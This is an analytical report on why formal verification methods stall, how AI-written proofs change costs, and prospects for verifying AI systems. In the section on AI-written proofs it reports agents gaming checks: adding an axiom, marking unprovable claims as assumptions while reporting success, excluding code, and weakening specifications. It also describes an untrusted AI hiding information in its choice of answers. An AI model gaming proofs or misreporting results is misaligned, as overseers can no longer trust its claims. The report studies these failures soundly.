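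A conventional method that engineers have already tried on a real product probably has a 25% to 60% chance of eventually reaching certified deployment. The lower figure comes from the industrial railway papers and the correction for missing failures, and the upper figure comes from the uncorrected record. A method that exists only in a paper probably has about a 5% to 15% chance. Successful methods usually take 10 to 25 years to reach certified deployment from the first working tool, and often decades longer from the first theory. There are too few cases of monitors for a separate estimate. For learned controllers, the record supports only a loose upper limit.

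## Why methods stall or are abandoned

Fifteen of the 23 methods in the record have not reached certified deployment. None of them counts as abandoned, so the clearest evidence about why people give up comes from cancelled products such as Digital's VAX security kernel. Evidence about the stalled methods comes from surveys and from comparing them with similar methods that succeeded. The comparisons are more informative because most survey respondents were already interested in formal methods.

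### What the surveys found

The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for a study of barriers in American aerospace. Davis (2013), in *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, reports interviews with 31 people at nine organisations. Eleven worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's own employer, and one at the FAA. The team chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, though nine of the 31 were novices. Together they gave 120 answers to an open question about barriers, which the team's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, sorts into groups:

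| Barrier | Answers | A common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | People need general education on formal methods |
| Tools | 20 | Tools are not user-friendly |
| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long for the project's schedule |
| Engineering | 11 | Requirements are uncertain |
| Certification | 11 | Authorities give no credit |
| Misconceptions | 11 | People are sceptical, sometimes after past failures |
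| Scalability | 10 | The approach needs a way to scale |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing |
| Cost | 6 | Analysis is too expensive or risky |

DO-333 was still new at the time, so some of the complaints about certification credit may already have been going out of date.

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 leading specialists, of whom 130 replied. Each could choose up to 12 limiting factors from a list. The most common choice was a lack of training (71.5%), while 66.9% chose academic tools that have limitations and no professional maintenance. Poor integration with certification was chosen by 46.9%, and high cost without immediate benefit by 26.9%. Only 13.1% agreed that other approaches outperform formal methods, but that figure means little because the organisers selected people for their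 prominence in the field, and so were unlikely to include engineers who had tried a proof tool and gone back to testing.

For railways, ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues, in *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting*, combined three questionnaires about what users want from a tool, not why projects ended. Replies came from 17 of 22 invited specialists, 86 of 500 people in railway signalling, and 44 participants at a conference, half of them academics. The top answers were maturity, ease of learning and a good fit with the CENELEC standards, although the questionnaires did not define "maturity" and the respondents may not represent the industry. Rizopoulos, Olsson and colleagues, in *Research Directions Regarding the Adoption of Formal Methods*, add that only 13.6% of the conference group considered low cost important. They also describe how General Electric's signalling division adopted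 a semi-formal modelling tool, partly under pressure from the CENELEC standards and from clients who wanted rigorous specifications.

The most detailed interviews are in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), for which Brugger, Denis and Müller spoke to 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise, 12 raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date as code changes, and 11 said verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements. Because 17 of the 30 help develop the tools they use, their complaints are more credible than their optimism.

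None of these surveys was designed to find people who had given up on formal methods. The most common complaint, a lack of training, explains little about why only some methods reached certified deployment, since the B method and unit proof reached it and also needed experts. Training and tools account for 47 of the 120 answers in Davis's study, but they are better seen as requirements of any formal method. Collins Aerospace (2026) still lists scalability and interfaces designed for experts among the barriers.

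### Six causes and what overcame them

The cases in the record suggest six causes that do separate methods from one another.

| Cause | A case that shows it | A case that overcame it | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precise specification exists | Daedalean's detection of aircraft in camera images | New York's Canarsie Line | Signalling engineers knew the rules and spent half the project's effort writing them down |
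| The proof does not scale | AstréeA, which still raised many alarms on 1.6 million lines of Airbus code | Model checking of interlockings | Most rules about a signal involve only nearby equipment, so engineers could divide the problem |
| The model of the environment is wrong or disputed | NASA's F-15, where the stability argument ignored the pilot's reactions | New York's Flushing Line | Engineers modelled the trains' real positions and stated their assumptions about other subsystems |
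| The authority gives no credit | seL4, whose proof about code goes beyond what EAL7 asks for | Unit proof at Airbus | Airbus negotiated an alternative means of compliance |
| Testing is cheaper or already required | Astrée, which replaced no compulsory tests | CompCert | The proof let manufacturers keep optimisations they would otherwise switch off |
| The sponsor or product disappears | The VAX security kernel | The B method | RATP needed the tool for its own line and shared the cost of developing it |

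The most direct evidence is for methods that lost a sponsor, because a cancellation has a date and people usually explain it. But losing a sponsor is often only the last step in a method's failure. Digital, for example, cancelled the VAX kernel after too few customers had placed firm orders.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a method will fail at practical scale. Checking railway interlockings is also NP-complete, but railways use constraint solvers for it every day because real stations are far from the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes from the NP-completeness of neural network verification that the methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That doesn't follow, though the limit may be about right for current tools.

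Dividing a design into parts helps outside railways too. In *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers at companies that use Dezyne, a programming language with a built-in model checker. The engineers dealt with scale by splitting their designs into components. Because the study covered only existing users of Dezyne, and one of its co-authors works for the vendor, it provides little evidence about designs that nobody could split.

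Scaling a method to ordinary software also requires handling messy code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers often test their methods on toy languages that lack macros, inline assembly and large libraries. The developers of Coverity, a commercial code analyser, had to handle the many dialects of C that customers' compilers accept before the tool could analyse any of the customers' code.

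An authority's refusal to give credit is probably a weaker cause than engineers' complaints suggest. The record contains no case of an authority rejecting a finished proof. More often, the authority already accepted something easier, or nobody knew what it would accept. Davis's interviewees worried about whether their tools would qualify, whether authorities abroad would agree, and whether certification based on formal analysis would hold up in court. The first applicant has to settle these questions and later applicants benefit, which discourages anyone from going first. For learned components, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to do the work twice if the FAA and EASA fail to agree on a process, and that the cost could rule the technology out.

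Neither Davis's groups nor Garavel's list includes a wrong model of the environment, possibly because a wrong model doesn't stop anyone from finishing a proof. On the F-15, the problem appeared only when a pilot flew the aircraft. Disputed models, such as the assumed braking values that Mobileye's safety rule for cars depends on, are easier to notice in advance.

### Specifying "detect a runway"

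Good specifications are hard to write even in fields where verification works well, as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) acknowledges. For perception, there may be nothing to write. Compare two neural networks. One copies a table *T*, such as the table of advisories in ACAS Xu, and its specification is

*N*(*s*) = *T*(*s*) for every state *s* in the table.

A computer can check this. The other network finds runways in camera images, and the corresponding specification is

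*N*(*x*) = the position of the runway in *x*, for every image *x* that shows a runway.

Nobody has a formula that defines "shows a runway" in terms of pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could determine without mistakes whether an image shows a pedestrian would already have solved the original problem. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of those then needs its own definition.

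Researchers have therefore mostly proved local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), this is attractive because nobody has to describe a whole set of images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data for automatic landing, mentions such guarantees for a network that helps estimate an aircraft's position. But a network that mistakes a road for a runway is still locally robust if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the image.

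Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, found a way to state a stronger property. Their network *P* looks at an image from a car's camera and estimates the distance *d* to a lane marking. They trained a second network, *G*, to draw the image that belongs to a given distance and a given angle *θ* of the car. The specification is then

|*P*(*G*(*d*, *θ*)) − *d*| < 0.25 m for every *d* and *θ* in a chosen range.

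This problem contains only numbers and two known networks, so a solver can work on it. Serrano and colleagues divided the range into 400 cells. For each cell, the solver returns a proof, a distance and angle at which the estimate is wrong, or no answer. The images were only 16 × 16 pixels, in black and white, and came from a simulator. The guarantee also covers only images that *G* can generate, so it excludes wet leaves on the marking if *G* never learned to generate them.

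*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses a geometric model of the camera instead of a learned image generator. This suits runways, which have a simple shape, much better than it would suit pedestrians.

Engineers can also stop trying to specify the perception network and specify the whole vehicle instead. *VERIFAI* (2019) does this because a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applies the idea to an aircraft that taxis using Boeing's TaxiNet network, where an error means straying too far from the runway's centre line. That requirement is easy to write down:

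|*y*(*t*)| ≤ *L* at all times *t*,

where *y* is the distance from the centre line and *L* the limit. However, a proof now needs a model of what the camera will see in rain, in glare or on worn paint, and realistic sensors are hard to model. All these approaches replace a missing specification with a model of the environment that someone can dispute. This is a good trade for a painted line in a simulator, but a much worse one for a busy street.

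*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that in practice engineers often just test a network on data kept out of training. It proposes monitoring the features a landing network computes internally, but acknowledges that a full explanation of such a network is out of reach.

### Which causes are specific to learned components

The specification is missing because the task involves perception, so even a hand-coded runway detector would lack one. But engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the rules down, so missing specifications and learned components tend to occur together.

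The ACAS Xu networks and the cruise-altitude network from Collins are exceptions because engineers can specify their correct outputs exactly. These networks have a few inputs with a clear physical meaning and imitate an existing table or algorithm. But a manufacturer can install that table or algorithm instead. This makes it harder to find a use for certifying learned components by proof, since the networks that are easiest to specify are often the easiest to replace.

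Scale is a harder problem for neural networks than for most programs. Engineers can verify a program one function at a time, but they can't divide a network this way because almost any weight can affect any output. Christensen and colleagues note that Reluplex's exponential complexity limits it in practice to small regions of the input space. Retraining can also change every weight and invalidate the old proof. Engineers can rerun a solver with little human help, though, whereas repairing a proof about a kernel can take a person-year.

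EASA initially excludes learned components at levels A and B, a barrier that conventional software doesn't face and that the agency could lift. For both kinds of software, formal methods can also stall or be abandoned because their models are disputed, testing competes with them, or they lose sponsors.

### Are proofs worth their cost?

Another explanation for low adoption is that engineers have judged, correctly, that proofs add little to good testing. The best-known version of this argument comes from Tony Hoare, who published the logic behind unit proof. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites a study of several thousand computer-related deaths, in which software errors caused only about ten. Hoare attributes this reliability to careful management, design reviews, testing, the correction of errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering.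 He argues that a failed test should lead a team to fix its working methods as well as the bug, and that debugging is more effective than it looks because the errors that cause trouble tend to show up early.

In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare admitted he had been "spectacularly wrong" in expecting testing to become ineffective as programs grew. He had also thought a serious accident might persuade managers to try proofs. But when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing. This was reasonable because a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error.

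The safety record of airliner software supports Hoare's argument. Even among Garavel's specialists, who had reason to answer otherwise, 38% thought that people can definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and several gave aeroplanes as an example.

Defenders of formal methods reply that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that critical systems need. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter for safety engineers, correctly makes this point about all statistical assessment of software, but a system can be very safe even if nobody can demonstrate that it is. Hoare's own exception is more persuasive. Security needs analysis of the program itself because attackers search for flaws that no reasonable set of tests would reach.

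In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller, who worked at Rockwell Collins, disputes that adoption is low. Miller argues that successes go uncounted because people associate the term "formal methods" with early prototypes and not with the tools that grew out of them. This is a fair criticism of surveys that ask about "formal methods", but it matters less for a record that follows individual techniques.

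The best direct comparison available between proved and ordinary software comes from C compilers. Random testing found many bugs in other compilers but no wrong code from the proved parts of CompCert, so a proof can remove errors that ordinary development leaves behind.

Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* concludes that the benefits of formal methods can be considerable but do not follow automatically. About 74% of the specialists in Garavel's survey expected formal methods to pay off immediately or in the medium to long term, but this was their opinion rather than a calculated return. Among the engineers and researchers in Brugger's study, one called verification "ridiculously expensive", and 22 of 29 said that its usefulness depends on how critical the software is. AI may change the balance of cost and benefit by making proofs cheaper.

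The company that would pay for a proof is also often not the one that suffers from the errors. Hoare cites an American government estimate that programming errors cost the world economy tens of billions of dollars a year, with users bearing most of the cost. A manufacturer may therefore have a good financial reason to skip a proof that would benefit its customers. Low adoption is poor evidence that proofs add little safety, though it is good evidence that makers of ordinary software rarely profit from them.

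Hoare's explanation for the success of testing also applies less well to neural networks. When a conventional program fails a test, engineers can find the faulty line and ask how it got there. When a network fails, they usually add data and retrain it, which may fix one error and introduce another. The good record of tested software is therefore less reassuring about learned components. This strengthens the case for a proof, but only where someone can write the specification.

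## How AI-written proofs change the cost and the delay

AI agents now write machine-checked proofs about existing software on a scale that no human team has attempted. In two projects with usable figures, they cut the human work by a factor of roughly 15 to 40. But reducing the work of proof alone would probably shorten the delay between a typical method's proposal and its certified deployment by only a few years, because most of that delay came from other work.

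### What AI has proved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI model Claude had helped to find the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verification has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and is about 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Length alone is no longer a practical limit on proofs.

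Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Many libraries already have fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed them random data. The pipeline turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems stating that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB, and Claude proved them. It found hundreds of bugs along the way and had to fix them before the proofs could succeed. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

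*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the closest comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new proof framework. xv6 was not designed for verification, and it runs on multiple processor cores, which the seL4 proofs still do not cover. But the xv6 proof does not yet establish that programs keep making progress or that they cannot leak data to one another.

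If both researchers worked full time, the xv6 proof took about 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 per thousand lines of code. The seL4 proof took 1.3 person-years per thousand lines, or 2.3 with its tools and libraries, which is 15 to 27 times as much human work per line. This comparison excludes computing costs, and the MIT team could build on methods that the seL4 team did not have. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, compared with 23 for seL4.

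Maintenance also takes less work now. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel, agents repaired all the proofs within several hours. By comparison, one change to seL4 took its team about a person-year.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a similar saving at the German security company secunet, where AI agents wrote cryptographic software in SPARK and proved it free of run-time errors. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. Supervising the agents took six hours, one-fortieth of that time, or about one-twentieth if review and preparing the agents' instructions are included. These ratios come from a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative only. Three modules together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of computing.

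Models have improved quickly on benchmarks. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and 82% in Dafny, which leaves much of the proving to an automatic solver. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the best rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

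In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The previous best result, on a different selection of theorems, was 27.06%. More is possible now than these scores suggest. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, some agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out, so their scores partly reflect the time limit.

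### Why it does not matter who wrote the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, it may take a while to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer, however it was found.

Lean and Rocq (the system used for xv6) apply this idea to whole proofs. Each has a kernel, a small program with a fixed list of permitted steps. For example, if a proof has already established *A* and "if *A* then *B*", the kernel accepts *B* as a next step. If an AI invents a step that isn't permitted, the kernel rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because a model's hallucinations do no harm there.

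The kernel itself could have a bug, so volunteers ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, on the Riemann proof. One of them accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two others come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that no hidden code could interfere.

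Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI that can add axioms can prove anything. One agent working on xv6 did add an axiom, to get around a kernel bug it had not noticed. At secunet, an agent marked the claims it could not prove as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Such exclusions are sometimes legitimate, so a person has to review them.

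### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that passes its proof and still has a serious bug. The library lets a program read a block of data in pieces. If the block has *n* bytes and the program has already read *p* of them, a request for *k* more should return at most

min(*k*, *n* − *p*) bytes.

The programmer wrote min(*k*, *n*) by mistake. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first request is fine, but the second starts at byte 40 and copies another 40 bytes. The last 16 of these lie beyond the end of the block and may contain someone else's data.

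The fuzz harness for this library reads only once, when *p* is 0 and the two formulas agree. The harness therefore never crashes on any input, and an AI can prove this. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover programs that read twice, as most real ones would. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

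Similar mistakes have happened in real projects:

- At secunet, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for SSH encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded because no specification mentioned the order of the fields. The first encrypted message to another SSH program then failed.
- The theorem that xv6's files survive a crash was at first vacuous, because it assumed that the computer restarts with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.
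- Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

Human teams also write wrong specifications, but *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents tend to weaken a statement or add an unsound assumption if this makes the proof go through. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built checkers for the output of automatic solvers, and their own tests had passed in every case that later turned out to be faulty. Independent review and deliberately planted errors exposed the faults.

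This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted its formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Few products have a formal specification that experts have already vetted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Their company sells verification services, but their argument matches the experience of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who found that changing specifications took longer than any other part of the work.

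### From the proof to the product

People must also review the model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor because the error blocked one of their proofs. An error that made a proof easier could have gone unnoticed, so they also compared their own model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor.

Proofs about compiled code, like those for xv6 and the 123 libraries, remove the need to trust the compiler. The secunet proofs are about source code, so they might not hold for the compiled program if the compiler has a bug. But a proof about compiled code covers only one compiled version. Theorem's pipeline builds each library for RISC-V with extra error checks, and most phones and servers run a different version.

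For larger programs, the connection between the proof and the deployed program can be even weaker. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy parts of the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copy. They tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The work has produced 418 bug reports, which is valuable, but only these tests connect the proofs to the interpreter people use.

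### Dividing the lag

The labour of proving caused much more of the historical delay in some cases than in others. On New York's Canarsie Line, interactive proof took nine of the 55 person-months that Siemens' figures account for, or 16%. For seL4, proof took 20 of about 22 person-years, or 90%. Yet 17 years after that proof, seL4 has no public certificate that relies on it. The wait for a tool that suited Airbus's programs accounted for 30 of unit proof's 37 years of delay.

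Proofs can still take a long time. Proofcraft, the company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm processors in April 2024 and the confidentiality proof 28 months later, in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026).

The first row of the table below divides a 20-year lag, the median for the dated successes in the record, into five parts. The division is a judgement based on these cases. "Other engineering" includes writing requirements, building the product and testing it. The three years for standards are a compromise between the cases of RATP and Airbus, which went ahead without a formal methods standard, and that of the ED-324 committee, which has worked for seven years without publishing a standard.

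| Scenario | Research | Proof labour | Other engineering | Standards | Approval | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pattern | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Proof labour falls tenfold | 7 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16.4 |
| Proof labour falls a hundredfold | 7 | 0.04 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16.0 |
| Also, research and other engineering go twice as fast | 3.5 | 0.04 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Research and other engineering go ten times as fast instead | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 6.1 |
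| Also, standards and approval go twice as fast | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.6 |

If proof labour originally takes *p* years of a total *T* and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is

*T* − *p*(1 − 1/*k*).

The saving cannot exceed *p*, so going from a tenfold to a hundredfold reduction saves only about four more months. Even if proving took half of the original 20 years, a tenfold reduction would cut the total to 11 years and a hundredfold reduction would cut it to 10.1.

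AI could save more time by speeding up research and ordinary engineering, and it already writes much of the code in projects like secunet's. Once those stages are short, standards and approval account for most of the remaining delay. AI can help a committee answer 1,800 comments on a draft, but the members still have to agree, and an authority may want to see experience in service before it accepts a new kind of evidence.

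For neural networks, cheaper proof labour would probably help less. Solvers such as Reluplex already work with little human help, and the main obstacles are computing time and missing specifications. Standards also add a longer delay for learned components than the three years in the table.

With cheap proofs, manufacturers may try methods they would previously have ruled out on cost, which would raise the share of methods that reach certified deployment. The calculation leaves out this effect, which could matter more than the years saved.

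### What authorities might accept

No regulator or standards body appears to have published a position on AI-written proofs as certification evidence. Existing aviation rules could allow them. If a trusted checker examines every proof, a manufacturer could argue that only the checker, not the AI, needs tool qualification. The argument seems sound, but nobody seems to have qualified even Isabelle, the prover used to verify seL4.

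An AI-written specification is harder to fit into the rules, because some objectives require independence. If one AI model writes the requirements, the code and the tests, all three may share the same mistake, and it is unclear whether a second copy of that model would count as independent. An applicant would take less risk if people wrote or closely reviewed the specification and left the proof to the AI.

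Railway assessors may hesitate to accept AI-written proofs because EN 50716 advises against machine learning. The standard's main reason is that engineers cannot trace requirements into a trained model. This does not apply to a proof that a separate program has checked, since the model never becomes part of the train. But until an assessor accepts this reading of the standard, the first applicant to rely on it takes a risk.

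## Forecasting when verification will matter for AI systems

Before 2030, formal proofs will probably affect how companies deploy AI, mainly through the ordinary software around AI systems. Proofs about neural networks will take longer to matter. A proof that a general-purpose model behaves safely in open-ended use has perhaps a 3% chance of mattering by 2035, although the most ambitious proposals for safe AI seem to promise something close to it.

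### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

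Suppose an AI system proposes how long to keep the water tank's valve open, starting from a level of 50 cm. With the earlier limits on inflow (2 cm a second) and closing time (three seconds) as the world model, and the same specification, opening the valve for *t* seconds is safe if

50 + 2*t* + 6 ≤ 100.

The verifier accepts 20 seconds and rejects 25. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system that made the proposal.

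The guarantee can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and place a sound upper limit on the probability of harm at level 9. They also want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong and a backup controller ready to take over.

If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is really safe with probability at least

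(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* = 0.001, that falls from 90% for 100 steps to 37% for 1,000. This is a good reason to approve a system for a limited time and check the model before renewing approval, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. But someone has to justify the value of *ε*, which is much harder for an economy than for a tank.

### Can anyone model open-ended harm?

One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser that provably will not make dangerous sequences. Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of all of them.

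Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that might happen. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it may be enough to check whether any of its proteins could let it enter a human cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as abstract interpretation raises false alarms about correct programs. Ammann acknowledges that even this check is beyond current capabilities. It would cover only one danger, since someone could insert a harmful sequence into cells by other means.

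Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but an accurate model inside a neural network is of little use to a verifier if nobody can extract and audit it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to defend feasibility, but advanced AI in general to argue for importance.

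Ammann concedes much of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. It also says that the approach offers no guarantees about large AI models themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the danger such limited applications would remove.

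Even in a closed domain, an untrusted AI system could hide information in its choice among acceptable answers. If the tank's verifier accepts any whole number of seconds from 7 to 22, the choice can carry four bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique, for instance that 22 seconds is the longest safe opening. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

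### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme began in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper" that would let advanced AI run things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers.

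Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA stopped a competition for £18 million of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped its second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

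Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. It funds tools that let many AI agents build proofs together, and teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks their software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

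ARIA has moved the programme from physical systems towards conventional software, where formal methods have their best record.

### How large a network can tools verify?

Eleven teams entered the annual competition for neural-network verifiers in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost and allow at most six hours for each set of related problems.

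The size that tools can handle depends heavily on the property:

| Property | Approximate size within reach |
|---|---|
| The output is acceptable across a wide range of inputs | Hundreds of nodes, as in ACAS Xu, and perhaps a few thousand |
| Small changes to one image do not change its label | Up to about 138 million parameters in favourable cases |
| A language model never causes harm | None, because nobody has written the specification |

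The second row refers to VGG-16, an image classifier among the competition's benchmarks. A typical problem is to determine whether changing certain pixels in one photograph can change its label. If the change is small enough, most nodes stay active or inactive throughout, which leaves the solver few cases to consider. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG-16, and most questions about its safety concern far more than one input.

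Large networks are hard to verify partly because errors in the bounds accumulate. If *x* is between 0 and 1, a simple range analysis gives *x* − *x* a range of −1 to 1, although it is always zero. Better tools track how values depend on one another, but they still lose some precision at each layer. If each layer doubled the width of the range, 100 layers would make it about 10³⁰ times too wide.

Rounding errors, which already weakened Reluplex's guarantees, are another problem. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, so a tool that gets one answer in 16 wrong scores zero. That rule is sensible for a competition, but a tool with that error rate would not satisfy DO-333.

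Developers can avoid verifying a large network by having an AI system write a small program and proving that program correct instead. MIT's Max Tegmark, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, describes in the talk *Provably Safe AI* turning a trained network into Python code and proving that the code adds numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and perception is an obvious case.

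### Statistical certification

Statistical certification estimates a network's failure rate without examining its internals, so it works for much larger networks. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions to which it applies. The developer would then use a sampling method called RoMA to show that the network stays within the limit.

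RoMA makes random changes to an input, such as added glare in a photograph, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a score would exceed a threshold. For example, if the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, and the calculated probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion.

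A small sample can appear to establish an extremely low failure rate, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Near the middle, a logistic distribution looks similar to a normal distribution with the same average and spread, and a statistical test on a hundred samples often cannot distinguish them. But the logistic distribution's probability beyond six standard deviations is about 1 in 53,000, nearly 20,000 times higher than the normal distribution's.

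*Bounding the Black Box* reports that RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. However, accuracy to within 1% is no evidence about failure rates as low as one in a billion.

To combine results for many inputs, the proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error. Estimating a failure rate to within *t* with confidence 1 − *α* requires about

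*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

samples. For *t* = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, *n* is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Plain testing is far cheaper if the network never fails, because 4.6 billion faultless samples support the same limit. At 1,000 images a second that takes 53 days, with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

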